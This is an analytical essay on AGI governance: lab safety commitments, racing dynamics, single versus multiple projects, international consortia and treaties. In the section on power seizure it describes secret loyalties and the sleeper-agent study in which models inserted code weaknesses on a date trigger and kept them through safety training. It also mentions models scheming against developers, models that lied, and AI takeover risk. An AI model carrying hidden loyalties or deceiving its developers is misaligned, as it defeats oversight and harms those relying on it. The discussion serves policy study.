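In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles without the promise (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles*), though the charter containing it was still on the company's website in June. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes instead that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation could be more useful than the old clause if it led several companies to stop together, but Altman doesn't say what would trigger it or what OpenAI would do if the others refused.

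*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company had also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. A mission statement's wording is weak evidence of how a company behaves. The charter clause mattered more because it was a specific promise, and keeping it would have required OpenAI to give something up.

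### Leading by example

Dario Amodei led much of the research behind OpenAI's early language models. In 2021 he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. He wanted the company to start his "Race to the Top" by publishing its methods, competing for staff, and giving the public detailed analyses of the risks to help people oversee AI. Amodei admits that being ahead makes this strategy work better but also speeds up the field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

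Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, OpenAI then heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch its chatbot, and rushed to release ChatGPT. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, the incentives to move gradually "crumbled". Anthropic's restraint did nothing to slow OpenAI because OpenAI did not know about it. A public commitment to wait might have worked better, though rivals would also have learned from it that there was something worth hurrying for.

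Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. That spring TechCrunch obtained a document in which the company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This is much closer to a plan to win than a plan to set an example. The prediction also looks wrong so far, since Chinese developers are still only months behind.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed its own deal with the military on 28 February. Desmarais reports that some users then boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude. So customers can reward a company for acting on a principle, as Amodei's theory predicts, but a competitor can take the business that the company turns down.

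### Straight to superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. The company said its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. With no earlier products to launch, it would have no commercial reason to rush. It planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them. Investors had put in about $3 billion by 2025, although the company had published almost nothing about its methods.

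Safe Superintelligence avoided releasing products, but competitors still pursued it. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and, when that failed, hired Daniel Gross, the startup's co-founder and chief executive.

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to see releasing AI gradually and in advance as more important. He argued that people find it hard to imagine what a very powerful AI would be like, so they need to see one. He still saw merit in working away from market pressure, but thought that even a company going straight to superintelligence would have to release it in steps. He also predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, companies would grow more frightened of it and fierce competitors would start to cooperate on safety.

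This differs from the view in his 2016 email, but the two are compatible because a company can show people what a system does without explaining how to build it. In 2016 he was mainly worried about what outsiders would do with information, but by 2025 he thought they would respond badly without it.

### Would the field have raced anyway?

Critics of these groups say that each attempt to lead safely produced another competitor. Distrust of Google and DeepMind led to OpenAI, as the emails show very clearly, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence.

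However, a new company does not necessarily speed up progress. Sutskever, a leading scientist, worked at Google before he joined OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Google would have had one less rival, but it might have kept him.

Defenders can also point to companies that were investing heavily without any safety mission. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. That same year, researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Somebody would very probably have built large language models without OpenAI.

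The critics have a stronger case about timing. DeepMind underestimated the value of making models bigger until about 2019 and fell behind. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but didn't release it. OpenAI bet on bigger models early. After it released ChatGPT, Google reorganised its research and investors poured money into the field. This probably brought the race forward, but whether by one year or five is a guess.

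The best evidence would be the plans that Google, Facebook and the Chinese companies had before they saw OpenAI's results, including their computing budgets and release schedules. If Google was already preparing to train much larger models in 2019, the defenders are right and OpenAI changed little. If the companies' computing budgets jumped only after GPT-3 or ChatGPT, the critics are right. The documents presumably exist, but hardly any are public. OpenAI's own emails came out because its founders went to court against each other, but lawsuits are not a dependable way to learn about the other companies.

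Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, and his book includes the argument that rivalry between the United States and China made it almost impossible to calm the rivalry between American companies. *Book review: The Infinity Machine* disagrees, because Musk and Altman seem to have started a race for reasons that had nothing to do with China. The emails support this. In 2015 Altman was worried about Google. Musk brought up China in July 2017, after reading a news article, as "another reason to change course". Rivalry with China doesn't explain how OpenAI began, though it may well keep the race going today.

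### Did the careful companies make the others safer?

Even if Anthropic added to the race, it could still have reduced the total risk by making everyone more careful. In the urn model, for example, three projects with a 5% risk each carry a total risk of 14.3%, and a fourth with the same risk raises the total to 18.5%. To bring it back to 14.3%, the newcomer's example would have to cut the risk of all four projects from 5% to about 3.8%. If the newcomer's own risk is only 1%, the other three only have to improve from 5% to about 4.7%.

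That requirement is modest, so the defenders' claim is plausible if Anthropic is several times safer than its rivals. But the calculation assumes that projects fail independently and leaves out any speeding up of the field. Nobody can measure a single project's risk precisely enough to tell 5% from 4.7%.

Outsiders can observe whether practices spread between companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a promise of its own. The timing fits Amodei's account, but outside pressure could also explain it. The British government was asking companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the 2026 promises followed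 an alarming attack by OpenAI's own agents. Stronger evidence would be a practice that spread without pressure from a government or a scandal, together with internal messages showing that a company adopted it because it was losing recruits to Anthropic. Amodei has described such cases from his side, but none of the other companies has confirmed them.

It also matters whether a group keeps to a safety practice once it becomes hard to keep up. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company gave up that promise, TIME reported, partly because it saw little use in stopping alone while its competitors carried on. Two months later, OpenAI left its own promise to stand aside out of its new principles. Both companies had made these commitments when it seemed unlikely that they would have to act on them soon.

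Amodei says, however, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The early version of Claude and the training delay of November 2026 are well-documented examples. Most of the other cases rest on the company's word alone. Amodei also acknowledges that, despite its care, Anthropic has had incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe.

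Safety research has sometimes sped up the race directly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI from human judgments about which of two behaviours is better. It was a rare collaboration between the two rivals, intended as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Soares had worried that alignment insights would make AI more powerful, and this one did, although it came from laboratories that published their work and did not draw on MIRI's research. Most developers now use descendants of the method to make their models better behaved, so it is hard to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

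### The same few people

These histories overlap because some of the same people were involved in several groups, so they can't be counted as independent evidence. Musk invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and then started xAI. Sutskever went from Google to OpenAI to Safe Superintelligence. Several competitors could have formed because a few ambitious people found it unusually hard to work under one another, which would not show that careful projects always split. The histories also leave out cautious people who decided against starting a laboratory.

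None of the groups has carried out the secret leader strategy in full. MIRI kept its research private but was never near the frontier. DeepMind and OpenAI were at the frontier but published much of their work while they were pulling ahead. Safe Superintelligence intends something closer to the strategy, but it has not shown that it is ahead of anyone. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models for internal use, they will be the first real test of leading in secret, though with two leaders instead of one.

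Another part of the strategy, the hope that a trusted leader would persuade others to stay out, has fared worse. Hassabis could not persuade Musk, OpenAI could not keep Amodei, and no frontier developer has ever dropped out in favor of another. A new careful group would need a reason to expect a different result, particularly now that being among the leaders is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

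Leaders of all five groups have since moved some way towards cooperation. Sutskever has predicted that rivals will work together, and MIRI has gone further and called for a worldwide shutdown. The shift is weaker evidence for coordination when it comes from companies near the front, because an agreement that slowed everyone down would also protect their position. MIRI has no such position to protect, so its change of mind is somewhat stronger evidence.

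## Should one project replace several?

No frontier developer has ever dropped out in favour of another, so a government would probably have to reduce their number, either by merging the existing projects or by shutting down all but the leading one. Supporters hope that one national project would be more secure and less rushed than several companies. Opponents mostly fear what the people controlling the project could do with it.

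### Proposals for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single project in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that start-ups could not protect it from Chinese spies, so the US government would end up running the project. He argued that a healthy lead over China would then let the Americans slow down for safety. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes the same vision more critically, as an American and a Chinese project battling for "perpetual cosmic hegemony".

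In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in MeriTalk). Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, although the name suggests a single secret laboratory. The commission left the details to the executive branch. If the government contracted with several competing companies, it would add public money to the race without reducing the number of competitors.

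The US government has since worked more closely with the companies but has not merged them. In November 2025 it announced the Genesis Mission, through which the Department of Energy hopes to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that have together promised the mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The mission applies AI to science, and its contributors still compete to build AGI.

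In June 2026 President Trump asked companies to give the government access to their frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as closer to a licence. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

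Trump also said in October that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026). Altman had reportedly suggested in the summer that the leading companies each hand over 5% of their equity. A 5% stake would give taxpayers a share of the profits but very little control. Some critics of the industry want much more. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own.

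### Racing between Western companies

In an essay for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what would change if the Western AGI projects merged into one. They treat "Western" as roughly American, since most of Google DeepMind's data centres are in the United States.

The most obvious benefit of a single project is that American companies would stop racing each other. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it seems. Teams inside one project can also compete, and the government could restrain separate companies by law, for instance by requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model. On this view, the alternative to a merger is several regulated companies, which would be less dangerous than today's race.

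That assumption now looks optimistic. Two years after the essay, the United States has a voluntary review and an unpublished licensing framework. In the discussion under Forethought's essay, one author, apparently Davidson, later said he had become more worried about racing. He agreed with a reader that companies had released models that blatantly lied and that customers had used them anyway. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. In Polborn's 2025 race model, by contrast, the danger is greatest with two projects.

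### Racing with China

If American developers pooled their chips, they might move faster and gain a longer lead, which they could use to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, and might do so more efficiently.

Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 32 months away, so the American lead is eight months. If a merger makes the Americans 25% faster, they reach AGI in about 19 months and their lead grows to nearly 13. If China then also becomes 25% faster, it gets there in just under 26 months and the lead falls to 6.4, because equal speed-ups shorten both timelines and the gap between them by the same proportion. In this example, the merger reduces the original American lead if it leads China to speed up by more than about 18%.

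China could also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But Chinese developers are already short of chips, and merging their projects would not give them more. Hadshar and Davidson accept that this shortage could stop China from keeping pace, in which case centralising would lengthen the American lead.

One reader doubted that a merger would provoke China at all, because a model with given abilities is equally worth racing against or stealing whether one project built it or five did. The authors replied that the decision to merge would itself lead China to conclude that the United States considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate. If Washington merged the companies to make AI safe, China might draw a milder conclusion. But the authors expect the motive to be beating China, and the commission's wording supports that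 expectation.

### Would a merger slow AI down?

The essay treats slower American progress mainly as a drawback, since it would shorten the lead. Another reader considers the slowdown the most important argument for centralising. This reader argues that large government programmes are bureaucratic, so a merger would "massively slow down capabilities progress" and give alignment researchers more time.

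The reader's main example is nuclear fusion. In the 1960s many groups tried different reactor designs and learned quickly. Then one faction persuaded governments to put most of their money into ever larger machines of a single type, the tokamak, and progress became very slow. Other readers replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, so the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. The Manhattan Project doesn't settle the matter either, because hardly anyone in the West had been spending money on a bomb before it.

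AI companies differ from both cases because they already have the money and a method that works. One commenter thinks a merger would slow them, since progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and failed training runs. A single project would probably make these decisions less well than the best of several competing companies.

In the example with China, a merger that cut American speed by a quarter would delay American AGI by eight months and use up the lead. People who mainly want more time for safety research would see the delay as a gain, and people relying on an American lead would see it as a disaster. The authors called the first position reasonable, but said they did not favour slowing down in a way that also made people less competent.

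The authors accept that a single project would also be easier to stop deliberately. Fewer people would have to agree, and the project could investigate a warning sign, such as a model scheming against its developers, without a domestic competitor overtaking it. This is a better argument for centralising than the slowdown from bureaucracy, because a deliberate pause would come when researchers could use it.

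### Security against theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, so a rival state can catch up very quickly through theft. A single project would have fewer systems to secure than several would, and it could draw on the government's best protection.

But a single project would also be a more attractive target. Forethought expects it to face heavier attacks, and to face them earlier, before its defences are ready. It might also have more employees than the companies it replaced combined. If three companies with 100 employees each became a national project with 1,000, more people could leak its secrets or spy on it.

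Several readers thought the essay underrated the security argument, because a thief can choose the worst-guarded company. One of them gave a rough calculation. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. With three companies to attack, the thief has to divide the effort and has only a 33% chance at each, but the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%.

For three companies to be as safe as the single project, each would have to keep the thief's chance down to about 21%.

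This calculation treats a theft from any of the three companies as equally harmful. If the worst-guarded company is a year behind, a theft there does less harm because the thief gets an older model. But companies can limit each other's power only if their models are about equally good, so the 70% still matters to anyone who wants several projects for that reason.

One author replied that several companies need only be secure enough, even if one project would be more secure. This author expected the government to be able to protect two to five projects at level 4, and maybe level 5, on RAND's security scale. Level 5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In June 2026, a presidential memo told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).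 The memo shows that officials are willing to protect companies they don't own, but it doesn't show that they are able to.

Hadshar and Davidson think centralising is more likely to keep models away from weaker thieves, such as criminals and terrorists, than from China. China has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have more reason to try.

### How one project could make it easier to seize power

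A coup usually needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep working, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AGI could take over much of this work. Bostrom mentions that it could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military capabilities, and the people in control of it would then need far fewer accomplices.

A single project makes this easier, partly because it could keep its best systems to itself. Competing companies have to sell good models or lose customers, so courts, newspapers and opposition parties also get access to powerful AI. A project without competitors could sell weaker models at monopoly prices and use the strongest ones to extend its advantage.

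Its leaders could also build in what Hadshar and Davidson call secret loyalties, hidden biases in an AI system towards its developers or some other small group. An AI adviser used throughout the government might slant its advice in their favour, or a military system might obey a hidden command. Such behaviour can be hard to remove. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

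Rival developers are among the few outsiders with the skill to find a secret loyalty and a motive to expose it. If each of three rivals had an independent 30% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one would succeed is 66%. Several companies are therefore harder to corrupt in secret than one, although by the same arithmetic a theft from at least one of them is more likely. The 30% may be too high, since rivals usually see only each other's released products. Competition can also help a dishonest chief executive, who can claim that there is no time for proper checks.

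A merger would also leave fewer independent centres of power. The president can work much more closely with one project than with five. Anthropic could refuse to allow the government unrestricted military use of its models, which the head of a national project could hardly do. But OpenAI then made its own deal with the government, so having several companies allowed one to refuse but didn't stop the government from getting what it wanted.

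The law could bar a single project from lobbying or buying media companies, and could require it to publish its risk analyses. But a project with that much power might ignore the rules, and Forethought has not seen a plan that looks nearly strong enough to constrain it. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, compares a single successful project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which could give its owner control of the world. It also concedes that many separate projects might find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

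### Probably bad, with great uncertainty

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They hold this view very loosely, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

The guess depends heavily on how likely AI systems are to take over. The authors put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, and one reader objected that it hardly matters which humans control an AI if no human can. Suppose a merger cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but adds five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the takeover risk starts at 8%, the merger cuts it by only two points, less than the five it adds to the dictatorship risk. If the takeover risk starts at 50%, the merger cuts it by 12.5 points and is clearly worthwhile, unless the dictatorship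 would be much worse than the takeover. The authors reply that a merger might not reduce the takeover risk at all, because it could intensify the race with China. They add that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

Some supporters argue that centralisation is coming anyway, so it is better to design it well now. Training may become too expensive for more than one developer, or the leader may pull so far ahead that the others become irrelevant. Hadshar and Davidson answer that if selling AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can share the market and both make money. To help competitors keep up, the government could make the leader sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. They also predicted that the government could become deeply involved without merging any projects, which is what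 has happened so far.

They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. But both good versions need a competent and honest US government, either to run one project or to regulate several. If the government can't be trusted to run one, it might not be able to regulate several either.

### One project that only trains the base model

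One design in the discussion under the essay would split the work. One project would do all the pretraining and test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. It could adapt its models for those two tasks, but the law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five private companies would then fine-tune the models, turn them into products and compete to sell them.

If one project replaced several, only one Western organisation could make the underlying models more capable, so American companies would have nobody to race against in pretraining. The project could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying and persuading the public.

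The plan does more to limit the project's wealth than its access to powerful AI. The project would still have every new model first, and could train models to help with its own AI research. If someone planted a secret loyalty in a model during pretraining, it might also pass into every company's products. The companies would have experts who could look for it, but might hesitate to accuse the project because they would depend on it for their next model. According to the proposal itself, more work is needed to show that the limits would hold.

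### An international project of democracies

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes an international project in which governments check each other. His proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), takes its structure from Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network starting in the 1960s. Intelsat's members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it.

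The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four are included because the chip industry needs them. The members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Other countries that agreed to stop frontier training would get cheap access to the AI and a share of the equity, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

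The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to companies and countries, but only countries could vote. The United States could decide most questions alone. Major ones, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The founders' consent may be the more important condition, because if companies bought everything for sale and their shares didn't count towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, just over two thirds, but would still need five other founders to agree.

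MacAskill also plans for the possibility that the United States breaks the agreement once AGI exists. Half the data centres would be outside the country, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to consent before the weights could be decrypted. The protection is weakest while the model is running, because the chips must then use decrypted weights, and half the chips would be in the United States.

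The US government would give up some control in return for shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold the machines that make chips, though MacAskill admits that such threats look unlikely unless governments believe AGI is close. He prefers the project to private development mainly because it could pause without being overtaken. To get far enough ahead to do that, it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. AGI would arrive sooner as a result, which he accepts in exchange for more control over its development. Someone who doubts that the project would ever pause would consider this a bad trade.

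### Leaving AGI to investor-owned companies

Bostrom would keep AGI in one or more ordinary companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares. Governments would still regulate the companies and could place officials inside them, but the host country would promise not to nationalise them or force foreign owners to sell. He calls this open global investment and thinks the present system is already fairly close to it.

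Bostrom relies on property law because it is old and well tested, whereas a new international body would first be tested during an intelligence explosion. Wide ownership would also give politicians, pension funds and rich families in many countries a personal reason to oppose a seizure. A Chinese investor with a share in an American company's success might be slightly less desperate to beat it. Bostrom expects rival states to keep their own projects, but thinks they would have even more reason to do so if the United States had a national project.

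Bostrom also argues that investor ownership is more representative than it sounds. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population, so a US national project would exclude the other 95.8%. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, such a project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal say. He estimates that share ownership worldwide scores 0.90 to 0.92.

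But people could share in the profits without having much control. In one version of the plan, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while founders might hold shares with 1,000 votes each. A founder whose 1,000-vote shares made up 0.1% of all shares would then have about as many votes as all the ordinary shareholders together. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration, and he would like votes to be widely spread, but founders have good reasons to want them concentrated.

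The promise not to nationalise is also only as reliable as the government that makes it. Bostrom suggests strengthening it by giving several countries cryptographic keys to the American data centres. The computers would keep running only while enough of those countries regularly sent signed approvals, so no single country could shut them down but a large group could. He adds that laws would change too slowly to keep up with an intelligence explosion and that officials might have to work very closely with the company. That would bring back some of the closeness between government and developer that makes a national project dangerous.

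Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several, the question that divides Hadshar and Davidson from their critics. Several companies would limit each other's power, but a single company could pause more easily.

None of these designs stops outsiders from building AGI. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by creating its own satellite network, Intersputnik. Bostrom expects any AGI project to face rivals unless the countries capable of building one agree not to.

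## Can rival companies and states agree to hold back?

States that could build AGI will agree to hold back only if they think doing so serves them better than racing. Companies have the same choice, but the law may forbid them to make such an agreement.

### Does racing serve the racer?

People who want their country to race expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and weapons to dominate everyone else. They argue that if a hostile state is seeking that advantage, its victory would be intolerable, so it is worth taking risks to win first. Anthropic's position is milder. It wants democracies to secure a large AI lead over China by 2028 through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, and thinks this lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

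Two philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant much of this but argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner. They set out the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma and then change two of the payoffs:

| You | Your rival | Your payoff on the racing view | Your payoff as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
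| Race | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | 0 |

One argument for assigning a lower payoff to a race between both sides is that racers underestimate the danger. Solving alignment would remove only one route to catastrophe. A government could still misuse an obedient AGI, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop it. AI might also make it possible to locate nuclear submarines, and a state that feared losing its power to retaliate might keep its missiles ready for immediate launch. Laws and treaties take time, and better AI can't speed them up much. A race also makes safety research less useful, because discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if competition keeps developers from stopping. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

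Countries may gain less from racing alone than they expect. To dominate a rival, a country might need to be fifteen steps ahead rather than one, and the rival could steal its model weights or attack its data centres before then. An intelligence explosion could create a lead that large, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

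Only the order of these payoffs matters, and even the revised order slightly favours racing, because racing is better if the rival races and equally good if the rival holds back. So the argument against racing depends on whether a state's restraint can change what its rival does. Suppose the rival races with probability *a* if you race and *b* if you hold back. Treating the payoffs as exact values, racing is worth 3 − 2*a* and holding back is worth 3 − 3*b*, so holding back is better when *b* is less than two thirds of *a*. When the rival always races if you do, *a* is 1, and holding back is better if it lowers the chance that the rival races to less than two thirds.

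Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in mid-2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a real race to AGI, since their governments were investing little in frontier models and researchers still moved between the two countries. Treating a race as inevitable could therefore cause one. Their evidence is now more than a year old, and it is stronger for governments than for companies, which were clearly competing by then.

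Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, goes further in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), arguing that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Grace compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Each is tempted to sprint before a clumsier neighbour does, though sprinting may drown them all. On this view, the payoff when both sides race could be below zero, and holding back would be right even against a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility in a footnote but leave it out of their payoffs.

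Grace's argument is strongest if a second country joining the race makes catastrophe much more likely. If China would build the same dangerous system a year later whatever the United States did, American restraint would delay the danger by only that year. The delay could still be valuable, but a government that feared Chinese domination might not think it worth the risk.

### Deterrence by sabotage

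A state that doesn't trust its rival to hold back could threaten to wreck the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Expecting this, neither state would try to race ahead.

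Sabotage is attractive because it needs no treaty or inspectors, but it works only if each government believes the other would attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a well-defended project could leave missiles as the only credible threat, and that a government might fire them at a data centre it had wrongly identified. Sabotage also does little against better algorithms, which exist in people's heads and on many computers. As methods improve, a dangerous project will need fewer chips and become harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could gain time, but they can't say whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would. Under a negotiated agreement, governments could use the same time with less guessing about what the other side is doing.

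### A deal that keeps development going

The most detailed version of the coordinated strategy is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, the US government chooses wisely throughout because the plan is a policy recommendation, while other countries behave as the AI Futures Project expects them to in real life.

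Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors can ensure that they go only to licensed buyers.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for the enormous data centres that hold most of them. The authors expect this to find 98.5% of the chips.
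3. They move the chips to licensed data centres with monitoring equipment, which the other country's auditors may inspect. The equipment would take one or two years to develop.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be and raise it together. Companies still train and sell models below the ceiling.
5. Companies publish their research almost as soon as they do it.

American leaders in the scenario accept the deal because they want to slow down and can't do so safely while China continues. China accepts because it is losing and prefers an enforced tie to defeat. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In an interview posted by Rodriguez and Cox, he describes the intended pace of AI research as "progress every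 year but it's not crazy".

In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo says companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". This goes further than his earlier proposals because anyone could read the companies' code and experimental results and buy time on their research computers. As in Gan's model, it would also weaken the motive to race, because no company could keep a better algorithm to itself.

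The drawback is that secret projects could read the research too. The paper's guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them, compared with 14% if researchers lived and worked inside sealed data centres. The paper accepts this leakage because it treats governments making bad rules in private as a greater concern than secret projects.

### Why the plan wants more companies at the front

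Under Plan A, the leading companies' rivals catch up. The United States' share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Other countries hold the remaining 45% in 2040. Several companies in several countries have similarly good models, and none can gain a large lead.

A shared ceiling undercuts the argument that fewer developers mean less risk, because that argument assumes each developer can decide alone to build something dangerous. A sixth company would be bound by the same limit as the first five, so adding it wouldn't add another independent chance of catastrophe. It wouldn't add another party to the central negotiation either, since the two governments make the bargain and enforce it on everyone. A developer would also no longer need a lead to be able to pause, because its rivals would have to pause too.

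Having more companies then protects against power concentration, much as Hadshar and Davidson argue, and published training records would make a secret loyalty easier to find. A president could not dominate the world through a single company if its foreign rivals had equally good models. The same change makes the deal more attractive to China and other countries, which would have little reason to sign one that preserved an American monopoly.

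All these benefits depend on the ceiling holding. If the deal collapsed, the world would have more leading competitors than before, with far more chips. In the scenario, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the governments hold back improvements in software. The authors estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion five times faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These times are probably too short, because some experiments take a week however many chips are available, but even a two-month explosion would leave little time to respond.

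The proposed remedy is to put each country's new data centres where its rival can destroy them. The United States would build in Mongolia and China would build in Canada, so if either cheated, both would lose their computers.

It is doubtful that a government would carry out this threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages the first attack. Here, if the United States cheated, China would have to attack first, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return, and by the 2030s much of its economy would depend on them. The attack could also come too late if China hesitated for even a few days. If the United States had already copied its new model to a safe place, the attack would cause huge losses without undoing the damage.

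### A treaty that stops development

Researchers at MIRI would avoid this build-up by banning the most dangerous work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, modelled partly on nuclear agreements. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, and a technical body would run inspections. New decisions would need both countries' consent. The head of the technical body could tighten some limits immediately, for up to thirty days, to avoid dangerous delays.

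| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reach superintelligence slowly, around 2040 | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades |
| Training | Legal below a ceiling that rises over time | Illegal above 10²⁴ calculations, with monitoring from 10²² |
| Chips | Rapid growth in licensed data centres | No unmonitored cluster larger than 16 H100s |
| Research | Public, with bans on particular methods | Illegal if it advances general AI |
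| Response to cheating | Destruction of both sides' data centres | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the treaty's training limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

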